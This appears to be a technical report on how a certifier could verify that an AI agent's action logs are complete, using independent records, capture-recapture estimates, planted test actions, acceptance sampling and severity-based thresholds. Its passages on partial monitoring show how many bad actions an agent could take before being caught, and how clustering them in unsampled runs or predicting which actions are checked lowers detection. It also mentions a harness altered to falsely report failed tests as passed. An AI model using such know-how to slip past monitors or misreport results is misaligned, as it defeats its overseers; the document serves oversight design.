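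The best independent record depends on the action. A bank statement works well for payments, and the gateway's log may be enough for changes. Reads are harder to check because they move no money and change nothing, so the best record is usually the access log of the system the agent read. A gateway can record only what passes through it. Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026) conclude in *guardscope* that 5 of 15 possible routes for an agent's actions bypass every control they considered outside the operating system's core.

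Model providers also hold useful records. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs, and each matched their ledger exactly. In later runs with two other harnesses, the provider returned copies of only 73% of the calls. These copies show what the model requested and what the harness sent back, which may differ from what happened. In one experiment, a modified harness reported to both the model and the log that failed software tests had passed. Records of how the test programs exited revealed the false report in all 11 runs where it occurred.

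*Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's action issue a receipt. This gives the operator less control over the evidence, but someone who requests all the receipts from a log can't tell whether any were left out. The paper suggests downloading the whole log or sending receipts to several independent logs, so that no single log can hide a receipt by omitting it.

### Estimating what both logs missed

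Reconciling the two logs leaves the bottom-right cell of the table empty, because that cell is for the number of actions missing from both. Statisticians can estimate this number with capture-recapture, a method also used to count wild animals. Theodoro (2026) applies it to agents in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*.

Let n1 be the number of entries in the agent's log, n2 the number in the gateway's log, m the number in both and N the unknown total. The agent's log contains m of the gateway's n2 entries. If the two logs miss actions independently, it should contain the same share of all actions:

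n1 ÷ N = m ÷ n2, so N = n1 × n2 ÷ m

For the invented firm, N is 9,800 × 9,700 ÷ 9,600, or about 9,902. Together the logs contain 9,900 different actions, so both missed an estimated two. The agent log's estimated coverage is 9,800 ÷ 9,902, or about 99.0%.

The estimate assumes that the two logs miss actions independently. Suppose an outage wiped another 500 actions from both logs. None of the three counts would change, so the estimate would still be 9,902 actions and 99.0% coverage. The true total would be about 10,402, and true coverage about 94.2%. When both logs tend to fail at the same time, the large overlap between them makes coverage look higher than it is.

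Theodoro's experiment replayed recorded agent sessions, with 316 to 353 actions in each run, and shut down the programs that forwarded two sets of logs at the same moment. On average, 6.8% of a run's actions appeared in no log. An estimate of the total number of actions from those two logs alone was about 54 too low, and its 95% interval, which should contain the true total 95% of the time, did so in only 10 of 277 runs.

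Theodoro then combined the two logs into one list and used the final state of the agent's environment as the second. The final state misses anything the agent later overwrote or undid, and in this experiment it showed only about 60% of actions. But an outage in the logging system does not erase it. With this record included, the interval contained the true total in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 planned runs, mostly for timing problems. If they all count as failures, the result is 269 of 300, which is too low to show that the method meets the study's 90% target.

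A certifier could not tell from the output that an estimate was bad. In simulations, Theodoro made the logs lose records 20% more often for actions that the final state could not show. The interval then contained the true total only 19% of the time, but it was barely wider than before. In another simulation, the agent could run many actions through a single batch call, which the logs recorded as one entry, and the interval contained the true total 76% of the time. Theodoro therefore recommends checking the design of the logging system: whether records share exact identifiers, whether every route produces an entry for each action, and which failures could affect several logs at once.

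Even in the successful runs, the estimate was typically off by about four actions, or just over 1% of the total. A 99.9% threshold allows only 0.1% of records to be missing. The error would probably be smaller with less severe outages, but this experiment gives no reason to think the method can confirm such a high threshold. The method is more useful for showing that coverage is too low.

If one trusted counter numbers every action, the certifier can look for gaps in the sequence. This works well when records disappear one at a time, but badly when the last records in a sequence are missing or when an action bypasses the counter. In Theodoro's main experiment, where no counter covered all the actions, the range estimated from gaps in the surviving request numbers included the true total in only 34 of 277 runs.

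### Planting test actions

A certifier can avoid some of these problems by creating actions that it already knows about. It could send the invented firm's agent 500 harmless requests, such as corrections to a dummy supplier's address, at random times during the month. It would confirm that the agent had made each change and then look for the matching log entries. If the log contained 495 of the 500, the certifier would estimate recording coverage for such changes at 99.0%.

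Test actions apply the two-list method with the certifier's own list in place of the gateway's. An outage at the firm can't erase that list. If logging failed for 5% of the month, about 25 of the 500 test changes would fall in the gap, and the certifier would find them missing even if the gateway had failed at the same time. For payments, the certifier could have the agent send very small sums to an account the certifier controls. The number of test actions needed depends on the threshold and the error the certifier will accept.

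The closest published test is in Shaw's *No Decision Without a Record* (2026), which studied a service that decides whether an agent's tool calls may go ahead. Shaw sent the service 155,946 requests, each with a unique identifier, over 70 runs, and deliberately caused a fault, such as a database crash or a full disk, in 65 of them. Every decision the service returned had a matching record.

Shaw also checked that the test could detect a failure. In five further runs, Shaw changed a setting so that the database confirmed a record before saving it to disk, and then crashed the database. The database lost seven decisions that the service had already returned, at least one in each run, and every hash chain still verified. A certifier should include a similar check, because a test that never finds a missing record might be unable to find one. Shaw built both the service and the test, so an independent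 repeat would be valuable.

Planted actions test whether the log is complete, but only for the kinds of action and the routes that the certifier includes. An operator that could recognise them might log them more carefully than ordinary work, so they should arrive through the same channels as that work and look like normal requests. They differ from planted errors, which test whether reviewers notice mistakes.

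The service that Shaw tested also shows how an operator can prevent some gaps. It saves the record of each decision before returning the decision, and returns no decision if it cannot save the record. An agent set to stop when it receives no decision therefore cannot act without a record. The log can still contain approved actions that never ran, because some decisions reach the agent too late or not at all.

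On one laptop, the service typically handled about 58 decisions a second for a single customer before delays became long. The invented firm's 2,000,000 actions a month average less than one a second, so the service would rarely be too slow. But the guarantee covers only actions that go through the service. If the agent can make a payment by another route, that payment won't be recorded, and planted payments will reveal the gap only if some of them take the same route.

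## How many actions must be checked before a threshold counts as met?

Suppose the certifier plants 500 test changes and finds all 500 in the log. This is good evidence, but it doesn't show that the log captures 99.9% of changes. A log that captures only 99.5% would still contain all 500 about 8% of the time. The number of checks a certifier needs depends on the threshold and on how often the certifier is willing to pass a deployment that falls short of it.

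Some checks need no sampling, because a program can match every payment against a bank statement or test every record for empty fields. Sampling is useful when each check takes significant effort, for example when a person has to trace an approval through several systems. To catch missing records, the certifier has to draw the sample from an independent record or a list of test actions, not from the agent's own log.

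### Lots, samples and acceptance numbers

Acceptance sampling is a method for deciding whether to accept a whole batch after examining part of it. It comes from the Bell telephone system, where inspectors had to judge batches of parts. *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (Dodge and Romig, 1929) describes a way to protect the buyer at the lowest inspection cost. *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) dates the first of the underlying ideas to 1924. According to *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US military used the method on bullets in the Second World War, since testing every bullet would have left none to ship.

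In acceptance sampling, the batch being judged is called a lot. For a coverage threshold, the lot is a defined set of policy-relevant actions, such as all the changes a firm's AI agent made in 30 days. A sampling plan has two numbers, the sample size n and the acceptance number c. The certifier draws n actions at random, checks whether each has the required record, and passes the lot if no more than c actions lack it.

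Let p be the share of actions in the lot that lack the required record, so p = 1 − coverage. If the lot is much larger than the sample, the binomial formula gives the probability that the lot passes:

P(pass) = sum over d = 0 to c of C(n, d) × pᵈ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵈ

Here d is the number of failures in the sample, and C(n, d) is the number of ways to choose d items from n. The formula treats every check as having the same chance of failure. In a small lot this is wrong, because each action the certifier draws changes the mix of those that remain. The exact formula for a lot of N actions, D of them without the required record, is the hypergeometric one:

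P(pass) = sum over d = 0 to c of C(D, d) × C(N − D, n − d) ÷ C(N, n)

For the firm's 2,000,000 actions the two formulas give almost the same answer. For its 2,000 payments they differ a lot.

### Two risks and two quality levels

A plan's operating characteristic curve plots P(pass) against the true quality of the lot. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* gives an example plan with n = 52 and c = 3. A deployment with 98% coverage would pass this plan 98% of the time, one with 93% about half the time, and one with 88% more than a tenth of the time.

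The curve shows both ways in which a plan can go wrong. Consumer's risk is the probability of passing a deployment whose coverage is too low, and producer's risk is the probability of failing one whose coverage is good enough. To put numbers on them, the certifier has to pick two points on the curve. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* defines the usual pair:

- The acceptable quality level (AQL) is the baseline the producer is expected to meet. Lots at this level should nearly always pass.
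- The lot tolerance percent defective, which ISO calls the limiting quality (LQ), is a level bad enough that lots should rarely pass.

A coverage threshold is a minimum, so it should be set as the limiting quality. A certifier who used it as the AQL would get much weaker protection than a minimum should provide. Under the 52-action plan, for example, 98% would be a reasonable AQL, but a firm with 93% coverage would still have an even chance of being certified.

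Both approaches have a current international standard. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), numbered ISO 2859-1, indexes its plans by AQL, which ISO now expands as "acceptance quality limit". It is meant for a continuing series of lots from one production process, and part of its protection comes from rules for switching to stricter inspection when quality drops. Besides factory goods, ISO also lists records and administrative procedures among its uses.

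A firm applying for its first certificate has no such series. ISO 2859-2, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2020), covers isolated lots and indexes its plans by limiting quality, usually with a consumer's risk below 10%. Its lowest preferred value is 0.05% defective, or 99.95% coverage, so a certifier who wanted a 99.99% threshold would have to calculate a plan from the formulas.

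### The zero-failure plan

The simplest plan allows no failures. If coverage is exactly t, each check succeeds with probability t, and all n succeed with probability tⁿ. To keep consumer's risk at 5% or less, the certifier needs

tⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(t)

The inequality changes direction because both logarithms are negative. Rounding up gives 299 checks for a 99% threshold, 2,995 for 99.9% and 29,956 for 99.99%. Each extra nine requires about ten times as many checks. Dividing 3 by the share of actions that the threshold allows to be uncovered gives a rough estimate of the number of checks needed.

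Once a deployment is large, its size hardly affects how many actions must be checked. For the firm's 2,000,000 actions, using the hypergeometric formula reduces the 2,995 checks by only about three. A firm with ten times as many actions would need about the same number of checks.

Cleverer sampling can't greatly reduce the number of checks either. In *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) study a similar problem in document search, where someone must read enough rejected documents to show that the search missed few relevant ones. They prove that any valid audit able to rule out m misses among N rejected documents, when there are actually no misses, requires reading on the order of N ÷ m documents, even if the auditor chooses each document based on the previous ones. A plain random sample that finds no misses already achieves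 this rate, up to a constant factor.

The 5% means that a deployment exactly at the threshold would pass one time in twenty, and a worse one less often. It does not mean that 95% of certified deployments meet the threshold, because that share also depends on the applicants' coverage. Suppose nine applicants in ten have 99% coverage, which the certifier regards as too low, and the tenth has 99.9%. Under the 299-check plan, nearly 38% of the certificates would go to deployments with 99% coverage.

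### What a strict plan costs a good operator

A deployment with true coverage of 99.9% has a tenth of the gaps that a 99% threshold allows, but it passes the 299-check plan only about 74% of the time (0.999²⁹⁹). About a quarter of such deployments would fail because the sample happened to include one of their few gaps.

Allowing one or two failures fixes this but requires a larger sample. To keep consumer's risk at 5%, the certifier needs 473 checks if one failure is allowed (c = 1) and 628 if two are allowed (c = 2). The table shows how often each plan passes deployments with different true coverage.

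| Plan for a 99% threshold | 98% coverage | 99% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 299, c = 0 | 0.2% | 5.0% | 22.3% | 74.1% | 97.1% |
| n = 473, c = 1 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 31.5% | 91.8% | 99.9% |
| n = 628, c = 2 | under 0.1% | 5.0% | 39.2% | 97.4% | over 99.9% |

If the certifier also wants to reject a deployment with 99.9% coverage no more than 5% of the time (the producer's risk), the smallest plan that works is 628 checks with two failures allowed. For a 99.9% threshold, the three sample sizes become 2,995, 4,742 and 6,294, with zero, one and two failures allowed. A deployment with 99.99% coverage passes these plans 74%, 92% and 97% of the time.

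The smallest sample can also lead to the most work. Dodge and Romig included the work of examining every remaining item in a lot that failed, which they assumed inspectors would do. In one of their examples, with lots of 1,000 pieces, a plan with 75 checks and no failures allowed requires an average of 340 inspections per lot, while a plan with 170 checks and two failures allowed requires 205. The same pattern holds for the firm's 98,000 changes if their true coverage is 99.99%, the threshold is 99.9%, and a failed sample triggers a check of every change. The zero-failure plan then requires about 27,600 checks on average, compared with about 8,700 for the plan that allows two failures.

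Dodge and Romig also assumed that inspectors would repair or replace every defective piece they found, but defective records are harder to fix. A firm can often rebuild the amount and date of a payment from its bank statement. But a note written weeks later about who approved the payment is much weaker evidence than a record made at the time.

An operator whose coverage is only slightly above the threshold cannot pass reliably under any sampling plan of reasonable size. Distinguishing 99.95% coverage from 99.9%, with the risks of wrongly passing and wrongly failing an operator both at 5%, takes roughly 31,400 checks with 22 failures allowed. In practice, an operator needs about 99.99% coverage to pass a 99.9% threshold reliably, and a certifier should say so when publishing the threshold.

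### Why each stratum needs its own sample

Suppose the certifier draws one sample of 2,995 from all the firm's actions. On average, the sample will contain three payments. If one payment in ten lacks a record and everything else is complete, overall coverage is 99.99% and the deployment passes 74% of the time.

Dodge and Romig advised inspectors to sample each part of a lot in proportion to its size if they suspected that quality varied within the lot. This makes sense when a defect is equally serious wherever it occurs, but in the firm's case it would guarantee a sample of only about three payments.

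| Stratum | Actions in 30 days | Proportional share of 2,995 checks | Checks needed for its own 99.9% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | 1,900,000 | 2,845 | 2,995 |
| Changes | 98,000 | 147 | 2,995 |
| Payments | 2,000 | 3 | 2,000 (all) |
| Total | 2,000,000 | 2,995 | 7,990 |

The 147 changes are also too few. Even if all of them have records, the certifier can claim with 95% confidence only that coverage of changes is at least 98.0%.

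For the 2,000 payments, the binomial formula gives a sample size of 2,995, which is more than the number of payments. The hypergeometric formula accounts for the limited number and gives 1,263. A 99.9% threshold permits two missing records, so this is the smallest sample that, if no failures are allowed, keeps the chance of passing a firm with three missing records to at most 5%. Under that plan, a firm with two missing records would pass only 14% of the time, even though it meets the threshold.

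Checking all 2,000 payments is clearly better. It removes both sampling risks, and the extra 737 checks take about six hours at 30 seconds each, or almost no time if a program matches the payments against the bank statement. This fits the original method, since Dodge and Romig thought sampling might not be appropriate for vital characteristics that inspectors could feasibly check in full.

If the firm must pass a separate sample in every stratum, consumer's risk stays at 5%, because a deployment with one bad stratum must still pass that stratum's sample. Producer's risk grows, however, since a firm with 99.99% coverage of both reads and changes would pass both zero-failure samples only 55% of the time. It would pass both 6,294-check plans about 95% of the time.

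A certificate that publishes a separate minimum for each stratum makes a stronger claim, because all the minimums must hold at once. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari handle such claims by dividing the permitted error among the targets. For reads and changes, each stratum would have a permitted error of 2.5% and need 3,688 checks with no failures.

### Missing records come in clusters

The sample sizes above assume that the certifier draws actions individually from the whole lot. Drawing runs and checking many actions in each often takes less time, because an auditor who has worked out what a run was doing can go through its actions quickly. But if a logging fault affects a run, it probably affects many of that run's actions.

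Suppose again that the firm's 2,000 unrecorded actions make up 20 of its 20,000 runs. The certifier draws 60 runs and checks 50 of the 100 actions in each. That is 3,000 checks, slightly more than the plan for a 99.9% threshold requires. Yet the sample misses all 20 bad runs about 94% of the time, so the consumer's risk is actually about 94%.

Survey statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Leslie Kish's work in 1965. It is the variance of an estimate under the actual sampling method divided by its variance under simple random sampling. When clusters are the same size, it is approximately

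design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of actions checked per run. The intraclass correlation ρ is the share of total variance that comes from differences between runs. It is 0 if missing records fall independently of runs and 1 if every run is either fully recorded or fully missing. When runs differ in size, the average m gives a reasonable approximation.

With 50 actions per run and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8. The 3,000 checks then provide as much information as about 278 independent checks, fewer than a 99% threshold needs. To match 2,995 independent checks, the certifier would have to check 32,346 actions from about 647 runs.

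At ρ = 1, each run counts as one observation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes this limiting case for groups of related test questions. Shaw's fault tests, for example, spread more than 150,000 requests over only 70 runs. If those runs were a random sample and each counted once, finding no lost records would show with 95% confidence only that at least 95.8% of such runs lose nothing.

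*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls dividing the sample size by the design effect a first-order heuristic and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each run has its own failure rate. For the example above, with the same ρ of 0.2, that model requires 275 clean runs instead of 647. But other patterns of failure have the same ρ. If about one run in 200 lacks a fifth of its records and the rest are complete, the certifier needs about 600 clean runs. The heuristic is conservative in both cases.

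A bigger difficulty is that the certifier has to know ρ beforehand. A sample with no failures contains no information about how failures cluster, so the certifier would have to get the value from earlier months or similar deployments.

The certifier can avoid this problem by drawing individual actions at random from the lot, regardless of which runs they belong to. The hypergeometric formula is then exact however the gaps are arranged. The main drawback is that the auditor would have far more runs to understand, since a random sample of 2,995 actions would come from about 2,780 different runs.

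Even a perfect random sample describes only the month it came from. If one outage caused every gap in March, coverage in April depends mostly on whether there is another outage, and March is only one month of evidence about how often outages happen.

### Fixing the version and the period

Dodge and Romig define a lot as pieces from a common source and recommend that everything in it be made under essentially the same conditions. A month of an agent's work often doesn't meet this recommendation, because operators update agents while they are running.

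Suppose the invented firm installs a new version after 20 days of a 30-day month. The old version recorded 99.99% of changes and the new one records 99.75%. If the agent makes the same number of changes every day, coverage for the month is 99.91%. The firm meets a 99.9% threshold only because the month includes the old version's records, even though the certificate will apply to the new version, which is well below the threshold.

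Each version therefore needs to be a separate lot with its own sample. A firm that updated its agent every week would need four or five samples of 2,995 changes a month instead of one. That is expensive, and it gives certifiers a reason to define "version" narrowly and operators a reason to define it broadly. Zhao offers a starting point for the definition by listing the evidence needed to show that a deployed agent is the documented one: matching identifiers for the model, the tool definitions and each control, such as the approval gate. For coverage, a corrected typo in a help page doesn't belong on the list, but the logging software and its settings do, since changing them can create gaps even if the agent stays the same.

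The policy also has to stay fixed. Zhao requires a claim to name the policy version, the actions and the period before anyone looks at the records. If the firm adds the approver to its list of required fields mid-month, a record that was complete on day 10 would be incomplete on day 20, and the month's coverage figure would mix two standards.

### Auditors make mistakes

Dodge and Romig's calculations assume that inspectors never overlook a defect. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari likewise assume in their main results that the auditor's labels are always right, though they extend one result to auditors who miss a known share of cases. The 2026 edition of ISO 2859-1 has a clause on inspection errors.

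If auditors recognise only a share s of inadequate records, the certifier can adjust the zero-failure formula:

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − s × (1 − t))

With s = 0.8, a 99% threshold needs 373 checks instead of 299, and a 99.9% threshold needs 3,744 instead of 2,995. This increase is manageable if the certifier has a realistic figure for s.

At high thresholds, wrongly rejecting good records does far more damage than wrongly accepting bad ones. If an auditor wrongly rejects one good record in 1,000, a deployment with perfect coverage would pass the 2,995-check plan only 5% of the time, as if its true coverage were 99.9%. Even one wrong rejection in 10,000 would reduce its chance of passing to 74%.

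A second auditor should examine every apparent failure before it counts. There will be few of them, and the certifier can decide in advance what evidence would reverse the first judgement. But rechecking only the failures won't catch inadequate records that the first auditor accepted, so the certifier would still need the larger sample to allow for them. A lenient second auditor could also raise consumer's risk by excusing real gaps.

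### Second attempts

If a deployment sits exactly at the threshold and has a 5% chance of passing on each fresh sample, the probability that it passes at least once in five attempts, without any improvement, is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With ten attempts, it is about 40%.

The certifier can set a total risk for all attempts and divide it among them. To keep the total at 5% over five attempts, each attempt could have a 1% risk, which raises the zero-failure plan for a 99.9% threshold from 2,995 checks to 4,603. The certifier has to fix the number of attempts before the first one.

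Each attempt at certification also needs a new sample of actions. Suppose an auditor finds that records are missing for three of 2,995 sampled actions, and the firm restores those three and asks for a recheck of the same sample. The firm would now pass, even though every gap outside the sample remains. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari rule this out by requiring fresh labels after a failed audit. They point out that the pass or fail result alone reveals something about where the misses are. The firm can still use the old sample to find the fault in its logging, but the certifier needs a new one to show that the repair worked.

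Extending a sample after seeing the result is a less obvious form of retesting. Suppose an auditor begins the 299-check plan, finds one missing record, and switches to the 473-check plan because it allows one. Each plan alone has a consumer's risk of 5%, but allowing this switch passes a deployment at 99% coverage 7.6% of the time. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) discuss tests in which an AI agent must fail every attempt at a dangerous task, and they make the general point that a rule chosen after seeing the results needs its own calibration. They also caution that results from prepared test states apply to real use only if the agent is no more likely to succeed in real use, which the test cannot confirm. A certifier who relies on planted actions must similarly assume that the log captures ordinary actions at least as reliably as planted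 ones.

The certifier can check a second sample if the plan includes it from the start. Dodge and Romig call this double sampling and calculate the risk over both stages together. For a 99% threshold, the certifier could check 315 actions, pass the deployment if none fails, and reject it if two or more do. If exactly one fails, the certifier checks another 283 and passes the deployment only if all of them have records. The total consumer's risk is 5%. A deployment with 99.9% coverage passes about 90% of the time and needs 380 checks on average, compared with 92% and 473 checks for the single sample.

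Repeated testing can also cause a good operator to fail. A deployment with 99.9% coverage has a 97.4% chance of passing the 628-check plan for a 99% threshold. If the certifier repeats the plan every month, the chance of passing all twelve times in a year is about 73%.

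## How high should the threshold be?

There is no established method for setting a threshold. A certifier could derive one from the harm it will tolerate, from the chance of catching an agent that misbehaves, or from what current technology can record. Nian and colleagues leave the values in their threshold vector open and expect the right ones to depend on a deployment's risks, regulation and policies. They suggest using expert judgement or benchmarking to find them. The three derivations give very different numbers for the invented deployment, partly because they suit different kinds of coverage.

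### Tolerable harm

The certifier can decide how many severe actions may go unrecorded in a period and work backwards to a percentage. If missing records fall evenly across all actions, then

expected unrecorded severe actions = N × m × q

Here N is the number of policy-relevant actions, m is the missing share (1 − coverage) and q is the share of all actions that are severe. If payments are the firm's only severe actions, q is 2,000 ÷ 2,000,000, or 0.1%. At 99.9% coverage, the firm can expect 2,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 2 unrecorded payments a month.

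If the certifier will tolerate H unrecorded severe actions, the formula becomes

threshold = 1 − H ÷ (N × q)

Tolerating two unrecorded payments a month gives 99.9%. Tolerating one every ten months (H = 0.1) gives 99.995%.

The right threshold depends on how many actions a deployment takes. A firm with ten times as many actions would leave 20 payments a month unrecorded at 99.9%, and would need 99.99% to leave only two. A flat percentage lets larger deployments leave a greater number of severe actions unrecorded, so a certifier may want to limit that number as well as set a minimum percentage.

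An unrecorded payment may also be correct. If one payment in 200 is wrong, two unrecorded payments a month will include a wrong one about once every eight years. By this measure, even 99% coverage might seem acceptable, since it would leave about one wrong payment a year unrecorded.

All of this assumes that gaps are unrelated to severity. Without that assumption, q has to be the severe share of missing actions, not of all actions. If 5% of the firm's 2,000 missing records are payments, 100 payments are unrecorded instead of two. The log can't show what share of the missing records are payments.

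Gaps are likely to be concentrated. Nian and colleagues note that records often omit or poorly represent error paths, retries, approvals and handoffs between agents, which are also where things tend to go wrong. Gaps can also cluster in time. When Shaw crashed a database that confirmed records before saving them, the service had returned every lost decision between 2 milliseconds before the kill command and 75 milliseconds after it. If a firm sends its payments in one nightly batch and the database crashes during it, most of the missing records will be payments.

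Applying the formula to the payments stratum alone removes most of the problem, because every action in it is severe and q is 1. A 99.9% threshold still allows two gaps, which could be the two largest payments of the month.

### The chance of detecting misconduct

A certifier might instead ask how likely the operator is to notice an agent misbehaving. This depends on how many actions a monitor or a person examines.

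Suppose a monitor examines each action with probability s, independently of the others, and recognises every bad action it examines. One bad action escapes with probability 1 − s, and k bad actions all escape with probability (1 − s)ᵏ. So

chance of detecting at least one = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

For a 95% chance of detection, the number of bad actions, k, must be at least ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − s), where s is the monitoring rate. This is the formula for the zero-failure sampling plan with 1 − s in place of t. At a monitoring rate of 25% it gives 10.4, so the agent must take 11 bad actions before the chance of catching at least one reaches 95%. At a rate of 0.2%, the agent must take 1,497.

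| Share of actions monitored | Bad actions needed for a 95% chance of detection | Average number of bad actions up to the first detection |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 5 | 2 |
| 25% | 11 | 4 |
| 10% | 29 | 10 |
| 1% | 299 | 100 |
| 0.2% | 1,497 | 500 |

Partial monitoring works well against small misconduct that repeats. Suppose a fault makes the invented firm's agent pay one invoice in 100 twice, which produces 20 duplicate payments a month. A monitor that examines 25% of payments has a 99.7% chance of catching at least one duplicate within the month, compared with 3.9% for a monitor that examines 0.2%. After catching one, the firm can look for the others and ask for its money back.

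For a single bad action, k is 1 and the chance of detection is s. If the agent sends €500,000 to a fraudster, a monitor with 25% coverage has a 75% chance of missing it. Even a detection may come too late to recover the money. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, cites an international assessment that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents fail. Every irreversible action therefore has to be checked before it is taken.

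The formula also assumes that the agent cannot predict which actions the monitor will examine, and that the monitor selects individual actions. If the monitor selects 25% of runs instead, and 11 bad payments all occur in the same run, the chance of detection is 25%, not 95%. A certifier should therefore count k in whatever unit the monitor samples. Monitors can also miss bad actions that they examine. If a monitor examines 25% of actions and recognises only half of the bad ones it sees, the agent must take 23 bad actions before the chance of detection reaches 95%.

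This derivation gives little support for a high recording threshold. If the log lost a random tenth of all actions, a monitor that examines 25% of logged actions would examine 22.5% of all actions, and the number of bad actions needed for a 95% chance of detection would rise only from 11 to 12. The danger is that the log is missing the bad actions. The detection formula is therefore better suited to setting a minimum for monitoring than for recording.

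### What is attainable

Recording coverage can come very close to 100% if the agent's actions have to pass through a gate that blocks any action it cannot record. Shaw's service does this when the operator sets it to block calls that get no decision.

With ordinary logging, the agent keeps working while the log is down. Suppose the invented firm's logging system fails for 0.1% of a 30-day month, or about 43 minutes. If actions arrive steadily, ordinary logging misses about 2,000 of them and coverage is 99.9%. A gate would miss none, but it would reduce availability by refusing or delaying about 2,000 actions.

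Shaw's fault tests show how this affects service in practice. With no fault, the service answered every request. When Shaw killed the database for 20 seconds of each 75-second run, the service refused 2,804 of 11,139 requests, about a quarter, and recovered within five seconds of the restart. Slowing the database was nearly as disruptive as stopping it. With 50 milliseconds of added delay in each direction, only about one in eight requests sent during the slowdown received a decision. When storage filled up, the service worked for a few more seconds and then refused every request until Shaw freed some space.

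Refusing an action can itself cause harm. An agent stopped halfway through a task might leave an unpaid invoice marked as paid. By default, the product that Shaw tested lets a call proceed if the client gets no decision, and writes a "gap marker" to record that the call ran without one. Such a marker would count towards recording coverage but not towards audit-grade coverage. A certifier has to check which setting the operator uses.

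Aegis is a gate from Nian's research group. According to *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026), it extracts all the text from a tool call's arguments, scans it for 22 patterns associated with attacks and checks it against the operator's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person. Nian and colleagues report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 consecutive calls, with 99% of calls delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. Aegis stopped all 48 attacks in a suite its developers assembled, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 benign calls.

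That 1.2% is based on six wrongly flagged calls, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 2.6%. All six were legitimate database queries with an "or" condition that resembled an attack. If the rate held across the invented deployment, Aegis would wrongly flag 24,000 actions a month, which would take a person 200 hours to review at 30 seconds each. For payments alone, it would wrongly flag 24, which would take 12 minutes to review. Other gates may interrupt more often. The review *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes one called Agent-Sentry that lets 95.1% of benign executions through. At that rate, it would wrongly stop 980 of the firm's 20,000 monthly runs.

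Aegis also limits each agent to 100 requests a minute. The invented firm's agent averages 46 a minute around the clock. If it worked only during office hours, it would average about 190, so the firm would have to spread the work across several agents. Yuan and colleagues did not test outages, and Aegis does not cover calls that bypass its software.

These false alarms come from judging actions. A gate that requires only a saved record would not refuse a query for being unusual. Recording is also much faster than having a model judge the action. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a gate inside an operating system's kernel, measured 0.73 microseconds to write a hash-chained record and 358 milliseconds for a model-based check of whether a call is safe. Shaw's records took longer, a mean of 12.9 milliseconds at low load, because the service waits for a database to confirm each one. Checking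 times also varied, from an average of 0.198 milliseconds for fixed rules in *AgentWall* (2026) to a median of about 2.1 seconds for the slowest checks in *Parallax* (2026), which send the action to an outside language model.

| Step before each action | Time per action | Added to a run of 100 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Write a hash-chained record | 0.73 microseconds | under 0.1 milliseconds |
| Apply fixed rules | 0.198 milliseconds | 0.02 seconds |
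| Scan the call and apply policies (Aegis) | 8.3 milliseconds | 0.8 seconds |
| Save a record to a database and wait for confirmation | 12.9 milliseconds | 1.3 seconds |
| Check safety with a model inside the system | 358 milliseconds | 36 seconds |
| Check safety with an outside language model | 2.1 seconds | 3.5 minutes |

Recording every action adds about a second per run, while having a model judge every action before it executes would add half a minute or more. These measurements come from different machines and mix means with medians, but the difference is far too large for that to matter.

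Judging only the risky actions would reduce the number of checks, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that switching off checks for low-stakes calls, reusing earlier decisions and checking calls in batches all leave openings for an attacker. It proposes a light check for calls that are demonstrably low-risk and a full check for the rest, and treats the rule for telling them apart as an unsolved problem. The tool's name is not enough to show whether a call is low-risk. In an example from *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a routine command that sets how many copies of a program should run becomes harmful when the number is zero. In the invented firm, a single tool might correct a supplier's address or replace its bank account number.

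Storage is a smaller obstacle. At an assumed 5 kilobytes per record, the firm's 2,000,000 actions fill 10 gigabytes a month, or 60 gigabytes over the EU AI Act's six-month retention period. But if the log also stored a 500-kilobyte document for each read, it would grow by nearly a terabyte a month.

The bigger problem is that such a log would be a second copy of the firm's customer files. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed audit records can conflict with data-minimisation rules such as those in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. They suggest redaction, restricted access and cryptographic fingerprints, but they have not established which of these leave a record good enough for an audit. With a fingerprint, for example, an auditor can confirm that a document is the one the agent read, but only if someone still has it. Privacy is a good reason to require fewer fields for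 reads, but a weaker reason to leave reads out of the log, because an entry can identify a file without reproducing its contents.

What an operator can record is a poor basis alone for a threshold, because it may have little to do with what an auditor needs. If a firm's payment system could record only 90% of payments, a certifier should refuse to certify the agent for payments rather than set the threshold at 90%.

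### How aviation grades coverage by severity

Civil aviation has long set coverage requirements according to how serious the consequences of a failure would be. DO-178C, the main standard that developers follow to get software approved for commercial aircraft, assigns software to one of five levels on this basis. Holloway's *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* sets out how much of the code's structure the tests must exercise at each level.

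| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Structural coverage required |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Modified condition/decision coverage |
| B | Hazardous | Decision coverage |
| C | Major | Statement coverage |
| D | Minor | None |
| E | No safety effect | None |

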